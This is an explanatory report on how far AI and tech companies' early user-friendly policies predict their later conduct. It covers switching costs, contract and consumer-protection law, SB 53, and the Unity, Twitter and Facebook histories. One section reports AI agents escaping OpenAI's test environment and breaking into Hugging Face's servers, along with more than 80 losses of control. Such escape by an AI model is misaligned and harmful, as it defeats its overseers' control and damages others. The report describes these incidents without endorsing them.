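# How well AI companies' early user-friendly policies predict their later conduct

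## Why companies start out generous, and when that tells you anything

AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have published policies that favour their users. A company may promise not to train its models on private chats or not to carry advertising. It may publish a model's weights (the trained parameters) so that anyone can download and run it. It may offer outside developers steady terms on its API (application programming interface), which lets other software use the company's models. Some companies have also promised restraint on safety, such as holding a model back until certain protections are in place. Each of these policies requires the company to give up some revenue, control or speed. Anyone who builds a business or a habit on such a policy has reason to ask whether the company's early conduct is any guide to how long the policy will last.

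"Promise" is too loose a word to cover both policies and commitments. A user-friendly policy is any published rule or practice that favours users or outside developers at some disadvantage to the company, and it may only describe the present. "We do not show ads" can be true on the day the company writes it without ruling out ads next year. A commitment is a statement about future conduct that the company invites others to rely on, such as "we will never show ads". Users can easily mistake a description for a commitment, and the company loses little when they do.

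A company keeps a commitment when it continues to act as it said it would. This counts most when acting otherwise would have been more profitable, so a pledge not to run ads is still untested if no advertiser has approached the company. A reversal is a change that removes the substance of a commitment, whether or not the company announces it. For example, if a company promises not to train on chats, then starts training on them unless users find a setting and turn it off, most users have lost what they were promised, even though the setting exists. A silent lapse happens when a company stops honouring a commitment, or just stops mentioning it, without an announcement. If a sentence disappears from a web page, it may be the first sign of a reversal or just tidying, and only the company's later conduct can show which.

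### Bargains, then rip-offs

Economists can explain early generosity without reference to a company's character. Their explanation starts with the switching cost, which is what a customer loses in money, time, data or contacts by moving to a rival. According to *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005), this cost arises whenever a customer makes an investment specific to one seller and would have to repeat it for another. Klemperer's examples are closing a bank account, learning a new software package and giving up an airline's frequent-flyer points. For someone who uses AI, the investment might be years of saved conversations or code written around one company's API. Lock-in occurs when a customer's switching cost is high enough for the company to worsen its terms without losing them.

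Switching costs can be large relative to the price of the product. *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey by Farrell and Klemperer (2006), reports one estimate of $3.43 for a household changing its brand of breakfast cereal, which is more than any of the brands cost. Another estimate put the cost of changing banks in Norway at about 4% of the customer's loan. These estimates are rough because the studies behind them assume that customers never think ahead.

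The core result can be shown with two companies, two years and one customer. Suppose either company spends $100 a year to serve the customer, and switching companies costs the customer $60. In the second year, the company that has the customer can charge just under $160, because the rival's best price is $100 and the customer would also have to pay $60 to switch. Both companies expect this, so in the first year they undercut each other until the price reaches $40, a $60 loss that the winner recovers in the second year. With yearly costs *c*₁ and *c*₂ and a switching cost *s*, the first price is *c*₁ − *s* and the second is *c*₂ + *s*. The customer pays $200 over the two years, the same as if switching were free. As long as the two companies are alike, competition gives the customer a first-year discount that offsets the later increase, even if the customer doesn't foresee it.

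Klemperer calls the early discount the "bargain" and the later recovery the "rip-off". For an AI company, free use, no advertising and a promise to leave private chats alone can all work as discounts, which the company can recover later through advertising, data collection and tighter usage limits. If that reading is right, the size of an early discount reflects how much the company expects to recover from locked-in customers and is little evidence of goodwill. Farrell and Klemperer add that pricing below cost on these terms is not predatory.

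They also warn that things usually work out less neatly, and that later profits may never lead to better early deals. Klemperer writes that in most theoretical models switching costs raise companies' profits, because each company focuses on its own captive customers instead of competing for its rivals', though he concedes that convincing empirical evidence is scarce. When lock-in comes from network effects, meaning that a product gains value as more people use it, companies give the discount to early adopters and recover the money from later customers, so a developer who arrives in the fifth year may pay the extra $60 without ever having been offered the $40 price.

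A company that must offer old and new customers the same terms, as is usual with a privacy policy, has to balance harvesting its existing customers against attracting new ones. Klemperer describes a "fat-cat" effect, in which a company with more existing customers gains more from harvesting them and so sets a higher price. If the same holds for policies, terms should tighten when growth slows, whoever is in charge.

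### Promises that stop paying

A company can make a promise sincerely and later break it, even if it has learned nothing new since. Economists call this time inconsistency, an idea that comes from the study of governments. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a government's best plan at the outset may no longer be best when the time comes to carry it out. In *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, Stokey (2003) recalls that this was surprising because the problem requires neither a greedy despot nor citizens with conflicting goals, and appears even in a society of identical households.

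The usual example is a government that wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences. But once the houses are up, paying for defences is sensible, and builders who foresee this will build anyway.

In the example of the customer with the $60 switching cost, a first-year promise never to charge more than $100 wins customers, and a manager can make it in good faith. By the second year those customers have signed up, and keeping the promise costs the company $60 for each of them. The only benefit is its reputation with people who have yet to sign up. Keeping the promise is now a net loss, even though no one lied and nothing unforeseen happened.

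This makes sincerity weaker evidence than it looks. A founder's evident conviction at a product launch bears on what the company wants that day, but its later conduct depends on its incentives when it has to keep the promise. Planned and unplanned reversals can also look identical from outside. In *The Next Great Distribution Shift*, Brian Balfour, who writes a newsletter on how companies grow, argues that platforms always open up, grow, close and then monetize. He allows that the closing is sometimes planned and sometimes a response to a later business need, but holds that the result is the same. He bases this on four successful platforms, which is thin support for "always". But he is right that motive is hard to infer. Someone who sees advertising arrive in ChatGPT cannot tell from the change itself whether OpenAI had intended it from the beginning.

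Time inconsistency also hurts honest companies, because customers who understand the problem will discount even promises a company means to keep. An honest company therefore has a reason to use what economists call a commitment device, an arrangement that makes breaking a promise impossible, illegal or damaging for whoever made it.

### When an early policy is evidence

An early promise, however generous, helps predict a company's later conduct only if companies that would keep it and companies that would break it make it at different rates. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of 100 young companies would keep a no-advertising promise once it became expensive and 70 would not. If all 100 make the promise, the chance that any one of them would keep it is still 30%. The same is true if 90% of each group make it, because 27 of the 90 companies that promised would keep their word.

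The estimate changes if the policy burdens insincere companies more than sincere ones. If 27 of the 30 keepers still make the promise but only 21 of the 70 breakers do, then 27 of the 48 promisers are keepers, and the estimate rises to 56%. So it helps to look for a feature that a company would readily accept only if it planned to keep its word.

Early generosity often lacks that feature, and sometimes it costs less for the company that plans to raise its price. In the two-year example, a company that plans to charge $160 later can afford to charge $40 now. A company that plans to keep charging $100 loses $60 on the same offer and never gets it back. Unless it has another reason to subsidise its first users, such as patient investors or a product that improves with use, the honest company will be less generous at first.

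A company could instead promise to pay each customer, say, $80 if it breaks its word. An honest company loses nothing by signing. One that would gain $60 per customer by breaking the promise would lose $20 after paying the penalty, so it either declines to sign or signs and keeps its word. But if customers have only an even chance of collecting, the expected penalty falls to $40 and breaking the promise becomes profitable again.

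Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights campaigner, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of the technology industry in *No One Is the Enshittifier of Their Own Story* (2024). He points out that the same people ran the same companies before and after their services got worse. In his account, four things had held them back: rivals to whom customers could leave, regulators who might punish them, tools such as ad-blockers that users could use to help themselves, and skilled employees who could refuse the work. As these constraints weakened, managers who had always pushed as far as they could were able to push further. The essay illustrates this claim without measuring it. But if Doctorow is even roughly right, early good conduct reflected the constraints of the time and predicts later conduct only while those constraints last.

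### Four views of what makes a promise last

People who have thought about this disagree, and some of the disagreement is about which case is typical.

Platforms' early generosity is a phase in "a predictable life cycle", according to Dixon (2018) in *Why decentralization matters*. He argues that they do all they can to recruit users and outside developers while they are growing, but when growth levels off, the easiest way to keep growing is to extract data from the users and compete with the developers. He writes that developers experience this as a "bait-and-switch", and cites Twitter's treatment of the independent apps built on its service as one example. Doctorow adds a stage in Pluralistic's *Tiktok's enshittification* (2023), arguing that platforms favour users first, then the business customers who come to reach those users, and finally shareholders, once both groups find it hard to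 leave. He presents Amazon as a model case because it sold below cost for years, then charged marketplace sellers fees that he puts at more than 45% of their prices. Both men chose their cases to make a point, and Dixon, who invests in cryptocurrency, was recommending blockchain networks as the solution. He concedes that Apple's and Google's phone systems had "behaved better", though they still took 30% from developers.

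Others expect competition and reputation to keep companies honest, and Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out what that requires. They assume that no court will enforce anything and that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. A company then keeps its promise about quality only if the future profits it would lose by cheating are worth more than the one-time gain. At an interest rate of 5%, the company stays honest as long as a year of cheating brings in less than 21 times a year of honest profit. At 50%, a rate that might apply to a company unsure of surviving, the multiple drops to three. Competition alone is not enough, because a company whose prices only just cover its costs has no future profit to lose and will cheat. Klein and Leffler conclude that customers must pay more than the competitive price to get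 reliable conduct. They also assume that every customer learns of the cheating at once and leaves, which is less likely when customers are locked in or the company breaks its promise quietly.

Oliver Williamson, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, emphasized safeguards because general promises to behave well are, he wrote, "easy to make". *Opportunism and its Critics* (Williamson, 1993) argues that opportunists will not keep open-ended promises, so dependence on another party needs the support of a credible commitment. His Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009), gives the example of a company that buys its supplier and promises to let it run as before and keep its own earnings. The buyer now controls the accounts, so it can move profits to itself by adjusting depreciation and internal prices. The remedies he lists include disclosure and audits, special procedures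 for settling disputes, and hostages, meaning something of value that a party stands to lose if it defaults, an idea he had developed in *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983). Williamson also counted a good reputation as one source of credibility, although people who cite him sometimes say that only arrangements outside management's control can bind. He thought that most people do what they say most of the time. The safeguards are for the exceptions, when the stakes are high, so a long run of small promises kept is weak evidence that a company will keep a big one.

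Finally, some hold that revising a promise can be the right thing to do. Nobody can write down every contingency in advance, and Williamson treats adapting to events as the central purpose of economic organisation. He accepts "efficient breach", the idea that under a well-designed contract, the parties are expected not to perform when performance would be wasteful. Anthropic has made this general kind of argument for revising its safety pledge. The argument is strongest when the company said in advance which conditions would release it, and when it was genuinely uncertain then whether they would occur. It is weak when all that has changed is that the company now has customers who cannot easily leave, since that was foreseeable from the start. A firm that breaks a commercial contract also ordinarily owes the other side damages, which is usually not true of a public pledge. Williamson limited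 efficient breach to commercial contracts, and thought that the notion of efficiently breaching someone's trust "experiences considerable strain".

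## Reading a commitment and finding who can enforce it

Some published statements create duties that a customer or a government can enforce, though most public pledges do not. To tell whether a statement does, it helps to ask, in order, who is making the promise, to whom, for how long, and with what exceptions; who may change it, and with how much notice; and who can sue.

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote on its blog that its assistant, Claude, would stay free of ads, and that the company would be open about its reasons if it ever needed to revisit that choice. It made this promise to the general public, so no customer has a stronger claim than any other. Anthropic set no end date and listed no circumstances that would release it, so it can decide what counts as a need. It offered to explain a change but not to give advance notice. A disappointed user would also struggle to sue over a blog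 post. Anthropic may well keep this promise for decades, but anyone relying on it is relying on the company's incentives and reputation, because the wording adds little to them.

Who made the promise matters because companies change hands, and a customer can end up dealing with a firm that never made it. The audience matters because companies often give businesses better terms than they give consumers. Anthropic's commercial terms bar it from training models on its business customers' content. That restriction remained in 2025, when Anthropic changed its consumer terms to allow training on the chats of users who did not opt out. A promise can also have wide exceptions. Before that change, Anthropic's consumer terms ruled out training on chats, except those that users had sent in as feedback or that the company had flagged for safety review.

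Most readers skip the clause on how the terms can change, which is often the most important one. In its late-2024 US consumer terms, OpenAI offered at least 30 days' notice of any change that would materially hurt users. All other changes took effect as soon as OpenAI posted them, and a user who disagreed had to stop using the service. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, also reserves the right to modify its terms. A company that reserves this right can later replace a term that favours users.

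### Contracts, blog posts and remarks

Terms of service are a contract, so a user can in principle sue if the company breaks them, but they often require private arbitration, rule out class actions and cap what the company can owe. OpenAI's 2024 terms capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. For someone on the free plan, the cap was therefore $100, which would not pay for an hour of a lawyer's time. Even when a promise is in the contract, the penalty for breaking it is close to zero for any one user, which is too small to make the promise credible.

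A large business customer can negotiate for stronger commitments, such as a fixed term, a set price, a right to inspect records and a rule that both parties must sign any change, and it can afford to enforce them. Smaller developers mostly click to accept a company's standard business terms, which may contain firm promises about data but usually let the company revise the terms. Both arrangements are contracts, so it helps a developer to check which one applies before building a product on an API.

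Blog posts are usually outside the contract. Many terms of service include an "entire agreement" clause stating that nothing written elsewhere is part of the contract. Under a doctrine called promissory estoppel, US courts will sometimes enforce a promise without a contract if someone reasonably relied on it and lost out. But the promise has to be definite, and a company that reserved the right to change its mind can argue that nobody should have relied on it.

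Executives' remarks are weaker still. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that he thought of advertising as a last resort, which expressed a preference without ruling out ads. Courts tend to dismiss vague boasts, such as a claim to take privacy seriously, as "puffery" on which no reasonable customer would rely. But a regulator can check a specific factual claim against what the company did, whether the claim appears in a speech, a blog post or an advertisement.

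### When one side rewrites the contract

US courts limit one-sided changes to contract terms. In the leading case, Joe Douglas had signed up for long-distance telephone service with AOL. Talk America later took over the contract, added service charges, an arbitration clause and a ban on class actions, and posted the new version on its website. Douglas did not visit the site for four years, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *Amending Terms of Service* (2007). When he sued, Talk America invoked the arbitration clause, which he had never seen.

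In 2007 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sided with Douglas, holding that parties to a contract "have no obligation to check the terms on a periodic basis" for changes. Stanford CIS (2007), a centre at Stanford's law school, noted that the judges believed no federal appeals court had previously ruled on contract changes that a company announced only by posting them online.

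The decision left companies considerable room to change their terms. FindLaw (2007) pointed out that the judges did not say what kind of notice would have been enough. A post on the legal blog internetcases, *New provisions in online terms of service of no effect*, raised the question of whether customers could agree in advance to give up their right to notice. Casady, reviewing the case law for companies' lawyers, writes that a valid change requires a contract that permits changes, proper notice and the customer's consent. A company that emails its users, waits a month and treats continued use as consent has a reasonable chance of meeting all three requirements.

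A Texas case went further, and a company's freedom to change its terms weakened its legal position. Blockbuster, a video rental chain, had arranged for Facebook to show customers' rentals to their friends. Cathryn Harris and other customers sued under a federal law that sets damages of $2,500 for each unlawful disclosure. Blockbuster pointed to an arbitration clause in its terms, which customers had accepted by ticking a box. But the same terms also let the company change anything "at any time, and at its sole discretion", with or without notice.

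In April 2009, in *Harris v. Blockbuster Inc*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas refused to send the customers to arbitration. Under Texas law a promise that its maker can escape at will is "illusory", and Blockbuster could have rewritten the arbitration clause even after a dispute had begun. The judge thought it irrelevant that Blockbuster had never tried to. Eric Goldman's 2009 law blog post, *Stop Saying “We Can Amend This Agreement Whenever We Want”!*, called Blockbuster's wording "industry-standard and entirely typical", which suggests that many other companies' terms were open to the same challenge. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor reported that a federal court in Virginia later reached a similar result against a retailer.

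A company can easily fix this defect, though. The Texas Supreme Court had earlier upheld an arbitration clause written by Halliburton, an oil services company, because Halliburton had agreed that no amendment would apply to disputes it already knew about. Halliburton had also agreed to give ten days' notice before ending the arrangement. A company that adds a sentence or two like these can keep its arbitration clause and still change its terms for the future.

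These cases also give users only limited help. Douglas and Harris both escaped a clause that a company wanted to enforce against them, but neither won a ruling that a company must keep a generous policy. If an AI company drops a promise with proper notice, a user's main right is to leave, which is worth less the harder it is to switch. Users have a stronger claim over chats they already shared under a promise of no training, because they can argue that the new terms do not apply to those chats.

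### How Unity promised not to change the terms, then did

Some developers have anticipated this problem and asked for a promise about the terms themselves. Unity, whose software many studios use to build video games, made such a promise after a dispute over its terms. In late 2018 it changed them in a way that suggested developers using Improbable's SpatialOS service were breaking Unity's licence. According to GamesIndustry.biz in *Has Unity repaired the damage done by its Runtime Fee plans?*, Unity then committed to tying its terms to particular versions of its software, so that a developer whom new terms would harm could keep using that year's version under the old ones. In 2019 Unity also began publishing its terms on GitHub, a site that records every edit to a document, so that developers could see what had changed and when.

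This was a good commitment when judged by the seven questions. It was part of the contract, named the people it protected, and directly addressed the risk that Unity would change its mind. Its weakness was that Unity could rewrite the document containing it.

Unity took down the GitHub record in June 2022, as Game World Observer reported, and removed the clause on older versions in April 2023. Few developers seem to have noticed at the time. In September 2023 the company announced a "runtime fee" for each installation of a game built with its software. According to PocketGamer.biz's *Unity removed its terms of service “because the views were so low”*, studios on the cheaper plans would pay $0.20 per install once a game had passed 200,000 installs and $200,000 in yearly revenue. The fee was to begin in January 2024 and would cover games that studios had already released.

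Developers then looked for the old clause and found archived copies. Unity said it had removed the GitHub record because so few people were viewing it. That may be true, but it does not explain why Unity removed the clause. Mega Crit, the studio behind *Slay the Spire*, announced plans to move its next game to another company's software.

Unity backed down within two weeks. Under the revised policy, which TechRadar described in *Game developers express concerns over trust following amended Unity Runtime Fee*, studios on the two cheapest plans would not pay the fee. For other studios, it would apply only to games made with or upgraded to the Unity version due in 2024, and a studio could choose to pay 2.5% of its revenue instead. Unity also restored its promise that developers could "stay on the terms" for the version they were using, and it restored the GitHub record, which Game Developer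 reported now went back to June 2016.

Unity cancelled the fee on 12 September 2024, a year after announcing it, and repeated its commitment on older versions. It removed the fee from its terms that October, and a reply on Unity's forum confirmed that the fee had never taken effect. The company went back to raising subscription prices, by 8% for the Pro plan and 25% for Enterprise.

A studio that had accepted the earlier terms and stayed on an old version had a plausible defence against the fee, but Unity backed down before any court could rule on it. Angry customers, some of whom could leave, defeated the fee. The old clause still helped developers show that Unity had gone back on its word, but only because someone had saved copies. Anyone building on an AI company's API can keep a dated copy of the terms for free.

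Even with the restored promise, a studio cannot stay on an old version for ever, because software ages and phone and console makers keep changing what games must support. A developer who wants to keep old terms for an AI model faces the same difficulty sooner, since the company runs the model on its own computers and can retire it.

### How regulators turn statements into duties

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can hold a company to a commitment that isn't in a contract. Federal law bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and a company breaks that law if it misleads consumers, even in a blog post, about something important to them. Individuals cannot sue under this law, so they depend on the FTC to act.

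In 2004 the FTC brought a case over a privacy promise that a company had rewritten. Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading course, had promised in its privacy policy not to sell or rent customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In 2003 it began renting it out, including the ages and sexes of customers' children, and a couple of months later it revised the policy to permit this. The FTC charged that the original statement had become false. It also charged that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was unfair in itself. In the settlement, Gateway agreed not to share the older data unless customers opted in, and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

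The sum was trivial, but the principle is important for AI. A company that collected chats under one policy needs the writers' consent, not just an updated web page, before it can safely use those chats under a looser policy, at least where the change matters to the writers.

Facebook's case shows how slowly such duties take effect. The FTC accused the company of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly making it public or sharing it. The order that settled the case in 2012 required Facebook to get users' express consent before overriding their privacy settings and to undergo outside privacy audits for 20 years. Facebook paid no fine, because the FTC generally cannot impose one for a first deception of this kind. The FTC can seek penalties when a company breaks an order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, over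 charges that it had broken this one. It also had to set up a privacy committee on its board, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance personally.

The FTC's 2012 order turned some of Facebook's ordinary statements into legal duties backed by large fines, but seven years passed before the company paid one. A promise already covered by an FTC order is much safer to rely on than one that isn't, and an AI user can check for such an order in the agency's public records.

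In February 2024 the FTC warned AI companies in a blog post that a company might be acting unfairly or deceptively if it loosened its data practices, for instance to train AI on customers' data, and told people only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. The warning restated the Gateway principle and added no new rule. Enforcement depends on whether the commissioners in office at the time want to bring cases.

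### The states' cases against OpenAI

State attorneys general enforce similar consumer laws, and in 2026 they turned to OpenAI's statements about safety. Florida sued first, in June. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) accuses the company of hiding serious risks while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children. The suit also names Altman personally, and PPC Land reported that the state wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

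On 14 October eight more states filed separate suits: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Many of their allegations concern harm to users, such as dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide. The Associated Press reported in *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) that the states also accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing while the company undermined safety in pursuit of profit. The states want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. Some also want limits on self-improving models, Xinhua reported in *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them.

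California followed on 16 November with a suit that more directly contrasts OpenAI's statements with its conduct. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI had assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but that it missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents were getting out and failed to follow its own internal policies. He also says OpenAI has since admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the state was singling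 the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published since the incident.

No court has ruled on these allegations, but they show that a state can demand information that an ordinary customer cannot. Bonta had served a subpoena on OpenAI in September, as his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He complains that the company answered with little beyond public material. Subpoena power matters most for promises about testing or data use, which a company can break without anyone outside noticing.

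State suits can also lead to large payments. In August 2026, after years of litigation, Meta agreed to change Facebook and Instagram and pay to resolve claims over harm to children. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from Bonta's office, put the payment at about $17 billion, while the Associated Press put it at $18 billion. The settlement still needed a court's approval when Bonta announced it.

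Private groups are using the same California consumer law as Bonta. In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Unlike Bonta, these groups must have lost money or property to sue under the law, a requirement that California voters added for private plaintiffs in 2004.

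Each successful deception suit gives other companies a reason to say less about safety, because a company that promises nothing specific is harder to accuse.

### Making a safety framework enforceable

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, places its heaviest requirements on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a safety framework, a document explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models.

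That last duty is unusual. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a company faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework," fails to publish a framework, fails to report a serious incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. The National Law Review explains that companies must also give employees an anonymous channel for raising concerns and may not punish those who report violations. These protections give the state some chance of learning about a breach.

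The company still writes the framework and can change it without anyone's approval. It has to review the document every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days. A company that expects to miss its own standard can lower the standard first, and the public may not find out for a month. SB 53 makes a silent lapse riskier because lying about it would be illegal, but a company can still lawfully reverse a commitment if it announces the change.

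A reader also needs to check which document the law covers. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the best-known framework of this kind, and dropped a commitment to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. Williams and Freund note in a footnote to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had recently published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. A company with two documents can put modest duties in the one the state enforces and its larger ambitions in the other. A reader who has heard of SB 53 may then wrongly assume that the state enforces the more ambitious document.

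The first public test of the law came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group outside government, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking abilities as high, and the group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI read the wording differently and told Fortune (Nolan, 2026) that it was confident it had complied. Midas replied that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

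Midas's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that a company only has to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it". He was criticizing OpenAI for allegedly falling short, but his description also fairly summarizes how little the law requires. The Attorney General's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports another gap, which is that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. Under the law, a model's escape from its developer's control counts as a reportable loss of control only if someone is injured or killed. The front page of Bonta's complaint cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. So far, the general ban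 on misleading people has led to a bigger case than the law written for AI. The possible penalties also differ, as Facebook's 2019 payment was 5,000 times the most that SB 53 allows for a single violation.

New York's version, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and works much the same way. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no immediate danger to life. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

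The European Union's AI Act is stronger where the American laws are weakest, because it requires companies offering the most capable models in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks whatever their own policies say. Many have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to do this, including by writing a framework and keeping to it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can revise its framework in Europe too, but the Commission can find the new version inadequate, which California's Attorney General cannot do under SB 53.

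## How platforms treated developers after opening their interfaces

When Unity changed its terms, developers could at least quote an old clause, but most people who built software on Twitter, Facebook and Reddit had no such clause. They relied on free APIs that the companies had invited them to use and that had worked for years. All three companies later withdrew much of that access or charged more for it than most developers could afford.

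### Twitter

Twitter launched a free API in September 2006, within months of launching the service itself. *Transparent and Accountable Platforms with Open APIs* (Bastos, 2025) describes almost unrestricted access for accounts that Twitter had approved in advance. Developers used the API to build clients, or apps for reading and posting tweets. The Iconfactory, a small company, released a client called Twitterrific in 2007, before Twitter had its own iPhone app. Twitter welcomed these apps but made no promise about how long it would support them.

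Advertising gave Twitter a reason to reconsider its openness to outside developers. It began selling promoted tweets in April 2010 but, according to Stratechery, a newsletter on technology strategy, had little control over what other developers' Twitter apps displayed. Three days before announcing the advertisements, Twitter bought Tweetie, one of the most admired of those apps. The next year it advised developers not to build apps that reproduced its own.

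In August 2012 Twitter (2012) announced that any client needing more than 100,000 user tokens, roughly one for each person who signed in through it, would need the company's permission. Clients already above that number could double their users before needing permission to add more. Twitter said it wanted to give users a consistent experience. In the same post it sorted outside apps into four groups and said it was trying to encourage activity in three of them, including tools that analysed tweets for businesses.

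One company in that favoured group was Datasift, which bought Twitter's full stream of tweets and resold it with analysis. In 2014 Twitter acquired Gnip, a competing reseller, and in 2015 it moved to cut Datasift off. Stratechery had defended the cap on clients as sound business, along with Twitter's decision that spring to block Meerkat, a live-video app, just before Twitter released a rival called Periscope. But it called the treatment of Datasift a complete reversal, because Twitter's encouragement had drawn in investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars. This is the closest Twitter came to breaking a commitment. Dick Costolo was chief executive both when Twitter gave that encouragement and when it withdrew it.

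Twitter's relations with developers then improved. In 2021 the company deleted the passage that discouraged developers from copying its service and gave academic researchers free access to its whole archive. Anyone who judged Twitter by its recent conduct that year would have had good reason to be optimistic.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and the following January the main third-party clients stopped working without warning. Twitter said it was enforcing "long-standing API rules" but did not say which ones. Two days later, with the clients already cut off, it added a clause to its developer agreement banning substitutes for its own apps. Engadget's *Twitter’s new developer terms ban third-party clients* reports that this was the only substantive change to the 5,000-word agreement.

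The developers bore the cost. Twitterrific and a rival client, Tweetbot, sold subscriptions through Apple's App Store, and their makers had to return their 70–85% share of the revenue for the unused months, according to MacStories' *A Final Update to Tweetbot and Twitterrific*. Heber (2023), in *Twitterrific*, announced for the Iconfactory that the app was finished after 16 years and asked customers not to request refunds, because thousands of refunds "would be devastating to a small company like ours".

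In February Twitter announced the end of free access for most other uses. Musk blamed "bot scammers & opinion manipulators" and suggested that charging about $100 a month and checking identities would curb the abuse. But Social Media Today reported that access for large customers started at $42,000 a month, when the most expensive tier had previously cost $2,899. The $100 plan allowed 10,000 tweets a month, while academics had been getting up to 10 million for free.

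Few researchers could pay for Twitter data. In September 2023 the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 researchers at the request of Reuters. Dang, a Reuters reporter, found that 30 projects had been cancelled, 47 had stalled and 27 had moved to other platforms. Another 47 were continuing, some without a good supply of fresh data. The coalition sent the survey to its own members and to academic mailing lists, so the answers show that research was damaged but not what share of all Twitter research was affected.

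*RIP Twitter API* (Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues, 2024) searched eight databases and found 33,306 studies using Twitter data between 2006 and 2024. The yearly number grew by a median of 25% until 2023, then fell by 13%. Some researchers may have left because the platform itself was changing. But Murtfeldt and colleagues expect a further decline, since much of the work published in 2024 probably used data collected before the price went up. The losses included Botometer, an Indiana University tool for detecting bots, which Musk himself had cited. Josephine Lukito, who helped run the survey, told CJR's *Q&A* (2023) that it was effectively defunct.

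A fee might deter people who run bots, but deterring them does not require $42,000 a month. A former employee gave Dang a simpler explanation, that the company urgently needed to raise revenue and cut costs. *X rebuilds its third-party usage showcase* (Hutchinson, 2026) instead attributes the cut-off to an effort to stop AI developers from scraping data.

X, formerly Twitter, raised its API prices again in 2024, putting many connected apps out of business. It has since tried to win developers back. It introduced options for smaller developers in 2025, and in April 2026 it replaced its $200 monthly plan with pay-per-use pricing (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*). By October it had rebuilt a website that showcases what people make with its API.

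### Facebook

Facebook opened its Platform to outside developers in May 2007, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told them that social networks had been closed until then and that Facebook would end that. The first apps ran inside Facebook's own site and earned money from advertisements or virtual goods. In 2010 the company added APIs for apps outside its site. The Find Friends API, for example, let someone using a separate chess app see which Facebook friends already used it and invite others. *FTC v. Facebook, Inc* (Boasberg, 2021) gives this history in a ruling on the government's antitrust case, at a stage when the judge had to take the FTC's allegations as true.

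This kind of access is valuable to a new social app, which is of little use until people's friends join, but it also helps a potential rival grow. On 24 January 2013 Twitter released Vine, an app for six-second videos that used Facebook to find people's friends. The same day Justin Osofsky, a Facebook vice president, proposed shutting off that access unless anyone objected. "Yup, go for it," Zuckerberg replied, according to emails reported by Press Gazette. Facebook still offered Find Friends to apps it did not regard as rivals, so concern for privacy doesn't explain the Vine decision well.

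Privacy explains the next change better. Until 2014, people who installed a Facebook app could give it information about friends who hadn't installed it. In 2013 the researcher Aleksandr Kogan exploited this with a personality quiz. About 270,000 people installed the quiz, and Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people's data might have reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. In April 2014 Facebook announced that apps would no longer get friends' data and gave existing apps a year to adapt. This hurt honest developers whose products needed the data, but their users' friends had never agreed to share it. If Facebook had acted two years earlier, the quiz could have collected little data about anyone who hadn't taken it.

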